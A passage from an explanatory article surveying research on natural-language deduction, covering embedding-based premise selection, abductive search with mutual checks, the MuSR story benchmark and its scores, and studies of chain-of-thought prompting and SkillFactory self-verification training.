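| I have a coupon for the store | 12 | 15 | 16 | 14 |

The top three pairs include the rule about Sundays, as expected, because it contains the whole goal. But "It is Sunday" is the worst partner for the rule, the only sentence it should combine with, and the best partner for each of the three irrelevant sentences about the store.

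The additive score's penalty for similar premises may explain this. Without the penalty, the four columns would come in the same order in every row, assuming embeddings of equal length. The rule contains the words "it is Sunday", so these two premises are probably very similar, which lowers their score. But the deduction depends on this repetition, because the rule has a condition that the other premise satisfies.

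The heuristic sometimes works on arguments of this form. This example is in the dataset's propositional logic category, but it is also a case of modus ponens ("if A then B; A; so B"), and GPT-3 sums score 1.0 in the modus ponens category. Whether the sums work seems to depend on the wording of the premises and their competitors.

### Why the sums fell short

The results on irrelevant facts suggest one reason for the poor searches. Most real premise pools contain many sentences that the proof does not need. The average tree in EntailmentBank uses about four premises, so around 20 of the 25 in a Task 2 problem are distractors. The pool rarely includes a negated copy of a correct premise, so the sums' strength on negation helps little. The paper does not test this explanation, which is an inference from its results.

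Distractors cannot be the whole explanation, because Everyday Norms has none and the gap there is much wider. A premise can belong in a proof and still be wrong for the next step. Ranking by the sums favors premises that resemble the final goal, but in a long proof the first premises to combine may not resemble it much. The joint ranker was trained on pairs from every level of a tree, including early steps that eventually lead to the goal.

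The tuned embeddings did better than the original GPT-3 embeddings on three of the 14 reasoning types, worse on nine and the same on two. Sprague and colleagues conclude that tuning helped with the types common in EntailmentBank and harmed others. That is plausible, but they had no counts of each type to check it against, because ChatGPT gave inconsistent labels when they asked it to label the EntailmentBank examples by type.

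All but one of the changes are also small, at 0.04 or less. The exception is categorical syllogism, which fell from 0.87 to 0.78. Each type has ten deductions and four kinds of spoiled premise, so its score averages about 40 rankings, and one correct pair slipping from first to second lowers that score by about 0.01.

A mismatch between training and use may matter more, though this too is an inference. A search has to compare pairs for the same goal, but the training loss never makes that comparison.

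Choosing premises by word overlap alone, as BM25 does, is enough to prove nearly half of the goals in both datasets, so only the remaining problems can show whether a heuristic captures more than word overlap. Sprague and colleagues also found that BM25 could cut a large body of facts down to a small pool for the joint ranker to search. They warn that this may not work as well for claims that share fewer words with their evidence.

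The comparison has other weaknesses. The joint ranker was trained on EntailmentBank, which gave it an advantage on that dataset over SimCSE and the original GPT-3 embeddings. But tuning the GPT-3 encoder on the same dataset did not improve its results, and the joint ranker's largest lead was on Everyday Norms. The contrast dataset has only 140 deductions, all synthetic, and the paper describes no human check of them. Its results therefore suggest, but do not reliably measure, how well each method handles each kind of reasoning.

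### Newer encoders and other kinds of embedding

The encoders date from 2021 and 2022. Embedding models have improved a great deal since then, but reading texts together still has an advantage. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* introduced LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two descriptions answer each question. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to rank even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100.

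In a version of LIMIT with only 46 descriptions, the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the descriptions and questions together, answered every question correctly. This task resembles additive planning, which also looks for two texts close to a query. BM25 did very well on LIMIT, but its score fell by 89% when the researchers replaced shared words with synonyms. The 2023 results for BM25 may depend just as heavily on shared wording.

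Recent work makes short vectors a less likely explanation for such failures, although fixed-length embeddings have proven limits. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the vector length needed for near-optimal separation of relevant from irrelevant documents grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, provided each query has a limited number of relevant ones.

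Learning where to place the vectors appears to be the harder part. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and calculated good query vectors directly from the correct answers. These vectors retrieved over 95% of the relevant documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, whereas trained encoders rarely retrieved more than half. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where queries and documents are linked by reasoning rather than wording, a fine-tuned model retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for its training queries but 25% for new ones.

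For tuned GPT-3, too, a suitable arrangement of vectors may have existed that training failed to find. But additive planning is more demanding than ordinary retrieval because each premise needs a single vector that works in every sum that includes it. The ceiling that Wikum and colleagues measured may therefore not apply.

A different training method can improve retrieval. In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that contrastive training optimises ranking quality only indirectly. Their method makes small random changes to the vectors, scores the resulting rankings and adjusts the encoder towards the changes that scored well. With fewer than 5,000 training queries, it beat contrastive training on BRIGHT for all three encoders tested. This makes the 2023 result on tuning less conclusive, since Sprague and colleagues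 tried only a contrastive loss. However, nobody in these studies trained an encoder to rank sums of premises.

Some logical conditions are a problem for single vectors, however the vectors are trained. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, studied queries like "black or brown, and denim or satin". They proved that, for one family of such conditions, the length a single vector needs grows exponentially with the number of requirements. The alternative is to keep one vector for each token of a text and score a document by averaging each query vector's similarity to its closest document vector. The total size then grows only polynomially.

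They also tested a model that can represent a text as either one vector or many, using shopping queries and 50,000 product descriptions. After fine-tuning, the many-vector version found about twice as many correct products in its top two results as the single-vector version. It can still encode documents in advance, which was the main reason to use embeddings for planning. With premises, it might keep details that are lost when vectors are added together, but the shopping queries do not test whether a third sentence follows from two others.

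The closest counterpart in mathematics is premise selection, the search for earlier results that will help prove a theorem. Wei, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, list a benchmark called MIRB that includes this task. BRIGHT has related theorem questions, which require finding relevant theorem statements or solved problems that use the same theorem, according to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026). Both benchmarks test whether a retriever can find useful mathematics, but they don't show whether adding two premises' vectors would identify a pair that works together. Wei and colleagues also describe a move towards systems that alternate between retrieval and reasoning, much as SCSearch alternates between choosing premises and writing conclusions.

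Representations designed for logic have made progress on related problems. The subspace embeddings of Moreira and colleagues handle "and" and "not" better than ordinary vectors. Searching about 155,000 image captions with them took only 0.5 milliseconds per query, so they would keep much of the speed that made embeddings attractive. But besides checking whether two statements are both true, a planner has to work out what new conclusion follows from them.

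Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, start with arguments that already have premises and a conclusion. A language model separates the parts, and an entailment model then compares them with the parts of other arguments. The resulting embeddings beat several standard ones, including a recent OpenAI model, at classifying arguments. The method does not suit planning, where the conclusion is not available until the search has chosen the premises. It also requires running a model on pairs of sentences, which Sprague and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

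## From building proofs to testing language models

SCSearch and the embedding planner can only combine the sentences they receive. People often leave out a premise that seems too obvious to state, and without it neither system can reach the goal. In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague and colleagues removed one premise from each problem and built a system to recover it while proving the goal.

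### Working from both ends

Suppose the volcano problem lacks the premise "plants die without sunlight". As in SCSearch, a step model combines "eruptions produce ash clouds" with "ash blocks sunlight" and writes "eruptions block sunlight". A second model then performs abduction, or backward inference. It takes that conclusion and the goal, "eruptions can cause plants to die", and writes a premise that would lead from the conclusion to the goal, ideally "plants die without sunlight".

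Sprague and colleagues trained the backward model on EntailmentBank too. Each step with two premises and a conclusion gave them two training examples, one for each premise they could hide. The search keeps a queue for each direction and alternates between them. It samples up to ten conclusions for each forward step and 40 premises for each backward step.

The backward model needs more samples because its task has many acceptable answers. "Plants need light to survive" would also complete the volcano proof. The goal itself would too, but the proof would then be empty, and Sprague and colleagues found no general principle for ruling that out. They therefore measured whether the system produced the sentence they had removed, and counted a proposal as a match if a score combining shared words and entailment reached 0.7.

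As a safeguard, SCSearch hides the goal from the model that writes new sentences. Working backward loses this safeguard because the backward model has to start from the goal or from something derived from it. Instead, each model checks the other's output. When the backward model generates a premise, the forward model must reach the original conclusion by combining it with the premise already given. When the forward model generates a conclusion, the backward model must recover each premise from that conclusion and the other premise. The search discards any sentence that fails its check.

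### The price of checking

Sprague and colleagues compared the system with and without these checks. Annotators judged 50 steps for each validity figure in the table.

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises recovered, full EntailmentBank trees | 39% | 14% |
| Missing premises recovered, full Everyday Norms trees | 13% | 2% |
| Valid steps across the whole search | 40.4% | 72.5% |
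| Valid steps in top-ranked proofs | 52.8% | 87.0% |

Checking made the steps far more reliable, but it lost almost two-thirds of the recovered premises on EntailmentBank. A strict check can reject an intermediate sentence that the rest of a proof depends on. With checking, recovery fell from 76% to 53% when the missing premise was one step away, and from 25% to 8% in trees four steps deep.

The real loss is probably smaller. Annotators reviewed premises that the automatic score had counted as recovered, and agreed with 68% of those from the unchecked system and 82% of those from the checked one. Applying these rates to the EntailmentBank results gives adjusted recovery rates of roughly 27% and 11%.

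The checks also test only whether the two models agree, not whether a sentence is true. In one example, the search produced the false statement "Grass and a cow are both a kind of plant". From this and the fact that plants are living things, the backward model proposed that grass and cows are both living things. The proposal is true, but any proof containing that step is unsound. With its full budget, the system took one to two minutes per problem, far longer than SCSearch.

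### *Everyday Norms: Why Not?*

EntailmentBank covers only school science, and some of its steps are so trivial ("green is a color") that a model can skip them. Sprague and Bostrom therefore wrote 100 new trees by hand. Each describes a situation and derives a judgment about whether an action is appropriate. For example, a tree might use the premises that taking a neighbour's property without permission is stealing and that stealing is wrong. The dataset states these norms explicitly, so a model can assess whether a judgment follows from them without having to supply moral premises.

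Even without checks, the system recovered only 13% of the missing premises in these trees. The step models had been trained on science facts, and Sprague and colleagues write that the system could not produce a valid tree with the right premise within their computing budget.

### Guessing the premise without the goal

An end-to-end model seemed to do better. It was given the remaining premises and the goal, and generated the missing premise without building a proof. It recovered 56% of the premises on full EntailmentBank trees and 21% on Everyday Norms.

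Sprague and colleagues then trained a version that did not receive the goal, the statement the premises are supposed to prove. Without it, a model should have little basis for choosing the missing premise, yet this version still recovered 32% of missing premises on EntailmentBank. More than half of the original model's successes could therefore have come from a shortcut. Sprague and colleagues call this shortcut "premise algebra", in which the model writes a sentence containing the keywords missing from a set of premises.

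A high recovery rate is weak evidence that a model can do abduction, because a model can guess some missing links without reasoning from the goal. Given only "eruptions produce ash clouds" and "plants die without sunlight", a person might well guess that the missing link is "ash blocks sunlight". The guess is reasonable, but it relies on what a typical set of science facts looks like.

### From trees to stories

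*MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reported that large language models could solve both EntailmentBank and Everyday Norms "quite easily", even without consulting the supplied facts. It also explained the move away from systems like SCSearch, which start from a list of separate sentences and cannot handle facts scattered through a long story.

Their replacement, MuSR (Multistep Soft Reasoning), contains 756 problems in the form of stories. "Soft" refers to the everyday knowledge needed to interpret the clues. There are three kinds of problem:

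- **Murder mysteries (250).** The murderer is the one of two suspects who has a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect has only two of these, plus a suspicious but irrelevant fact.
- **Object placements (256).** People move things around, sometimes unseen. The question is where a particular person would look for an object, which is the last place they saw it put.
- **Team allocation (250).** Three people have to cover two tasks. The best assignment has the highest total score for individual skill and for how well the two people sharing a task work together.

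Each problem is built from its answer. For a mystery, a program picks the murderer and sets the facts that prove that person's guilt, such as "John has an opportunity". GPT-4 then expands each fact into more specific facts that imply it, and repeats this to build a reasoning tree. John might have had an opportunity because he had a key to the victim's study, and the next level might explain how he got the key. Each expansion produces two facts that go into the story and one piece of common sense that is left out.

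Automatic checks keep the tree from revealing the answer. In a murder mystery, for example, the word "motive" cannot appear in the lower levels, so the reader has to infer the motive from events. If an expansion fails, GPT-4 gets up to three tries before the program cuts that branch short.

GPT-4 then writes the leaf facts into a story. When it received all the facts for a mystery at once, it wrote a short summary that omitted about a third of them. Having it write one chapter per suspect and then joining the chapters raised the share of facts included to 93% and roughly doubled the length, to about 900 words.

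In a test on 25 mysteries, adding the automatic checks raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60% to 84%. Although the benchmark was meant to be hard, Sprague and colleagues explain that low scores at this stage usually came from ambiguous or unsolvable stories.

The method resembles the backward search of 2022, which also started from a conclusion and looked for statements that would support it. Any influence of one on the other is an inference, since the MuSR paper discusses the earlier systems as methods that cannot handle its stories, not as the source of its trees. The 2022 system, however, had to find one particular missing sentence among many plausible ones, while a story generator can use any plausible explanation. The variety that made abduction hard to score therefore helps make the stories different from one another.

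Human-written mysteries were another option, but a generator can produce new and harder problems when models improve or old problems leak into training data. Human-written puzzles can also be hard for people. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), people solve between 40% and 60% of the cases in *True Detective*, a collection from a puzzle website, and GPT-4 solved 38%.

### How GPT-4 and newer models scored

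To check that people could solve MuSR, Sprague and colleagues had three annotators answer each of 34 to 40 questions per category. The annotators read the same description of the solving strategy that appeared in some of GPT-4's prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Murder mysteries | Object placements | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4, story and question only | 64.8 | 43.0 | 64.0 |
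| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 65.6 | 41.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4, strategy described | 80.4 | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4, strategy and one solved example | 86.0 | 72.3 | 88.4 |
| Human majority vote | 94.1 | 95.0 | 100.0 |

Telling GPT-4 to think step by step changed its scores by about one point at most, and on object placements it lowered them slightly. Describing the strategy helped much more, so the scores reflect knowledge of the intended rule as well as the ability to apply it. In team allocation especially, a reader might sensibly choose an assignment that does not have the highest total.

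Newer models have improved on the 2023 results, but unevenly. Ahmadnia and Caragea (2026), in *ReHoPER*, tested several open models without solved examples and took a majority vote over 61 answers to each question. Wang and Zang (2026), in *ABACUS*, tested Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-4B on 608 of the questions and gave them four solved examples. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering, with Kimi K3 at its maximum setting.

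| | Murder mysteries | Object placements | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 70.8 | 55.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.5 | 53.7 | 78.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 86.0 |

Kimi K3 scores well above GPT-4's best result on object placements and about the same on the other two categories, but it is still below the human majority on all three. These comparisons are approximate because the prompts and question sets differ. The questions have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. Neither study tested the leading closed models on MuSR, so these figures do not show the best that current AI can do.

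Kimi K3 is a strong model, but it still got some mysteries wrong. In one, the victim had leaked a suspect's choreography to a rival troupe, which gave that suspect a clear motive for revenge. Kimi K3 accused the other suspect, based on a blackmail plot it had invented from an old report about someone accidentally swallowing cleaning fluid.

In Wang and Zang's own method, Kimi K3 uses 20 solved questions from a category to write a set of smaller questions and a program that combines their answers. A much smaller model, Kev-4B, then answers the smaller questions for each new story. With the questions and program, Kev-4B's score rose from 54.0% to 86.7% on murder mysteries, from 52.9% to 70.4% on object placements, and from 59.0% to 94.7% on team allocation.

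A simple weighted sum of Kev-4B's answers worked as well as the program on murder mysteries and team allocation, but scored almost 17 points lower on object placements. This fits how Sprague and colleagues built the problems. The best team is the one with the highest sum, whereas working out where someone thinks an object is requires following the moves in order and ignoring those the person did not see.

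Plain step-by-step prompting still makes little difference on average. Across Ahmadnia and Caragea's eight model configurations, starting the answer with "Let's think step by step" raised average accuracy by about two points on murder mysteries and one on team allocation, and lowered it by about one on object placements. Some configurations changed much more. On team allocation, Qwen3 with built-in reasoning turned off gained 14 points, while gpt-oss lost almost 13. Ahmadnia and Caragea note that the added phrase can override a model's own way of reasoning.

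### Where written reasoning helps

MuSR raised a broader question about when it helps to have a model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, a practice called chain of thought. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average performance rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

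Their own tests showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from cases with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. MuSR fell in between, with moderate gains on murder mysteries. This is slightly more favourable than GPT-4's result in 2023, possibly because the 2024 baseline told models to answer immediately, while the 2023 baseline gave GPT-4 only the story and question, so it could reason first.

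To find out why chain of thought helps, Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning and execution. For a mathematics problem, the model first wrote a Python program as its plan. It then either gave the answer directly, worked through the program in writing, or passed the program to a Python interpreter. For logic problems, the plan was a set of formal statements, and a theorem prover replaced the Python interpreter.

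The models usually had to work through a plan in writing, not just have one, to get most of the improvement. This suggests that chain of thought helps mainly with execution, by keeping track of intermediate results. The outside tools did even better in most cases.

In the 2024 study, "planning" means translating a question into a formal specification, whereas in the 2022 and 2023 papers on proofs it meant choosing which sentences to combine. The study's finding that written reasoning mainly helps with execution therefore does not show that choosing premises is easy, or that chain of thought cannot help with it.

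The study also covered only prompted reasoning in models from 2024, and Sprague and colleagues called for better-trained models and search-based methods. Sprague's next first-author paper addressed training. dblp's bibliography page *Zayne Sprague*, last updated in January 2026, lists no papers from 2026 and new papers from 2025 on evaluation criteria, chart reading, training data for reasoning models, and a training method called SkillFactory.

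In *SkillFactory* (2025), Sprague, Lu and colleagues tried to teach small models to check their answers and try again. They sampled many attempts at each problem from a model, had the same model judge them, and kept only the correct judgments. They then combined attempts and judgments into examples that always end with a correct answer. They trained the model first on these examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

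The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must make a target number from a given set of numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on puzzles with three numbers and then tested on puzzles with four to six. It solved 25.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 15.8% after reinforcement learning alone and 21.2% when it first learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model.

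The 2022 system used a second model to test each inference, whereas SkillFactory trains one model to judge its own work. That skill transferred only partly. The model's F1 score for recognising correct answers was 0.96 out of 1 on the three-number puzzles but 0.35 on three-digit multiplication. F1 combines the share of correct answers the model recognises with how often it is right when it labels an answer correct.
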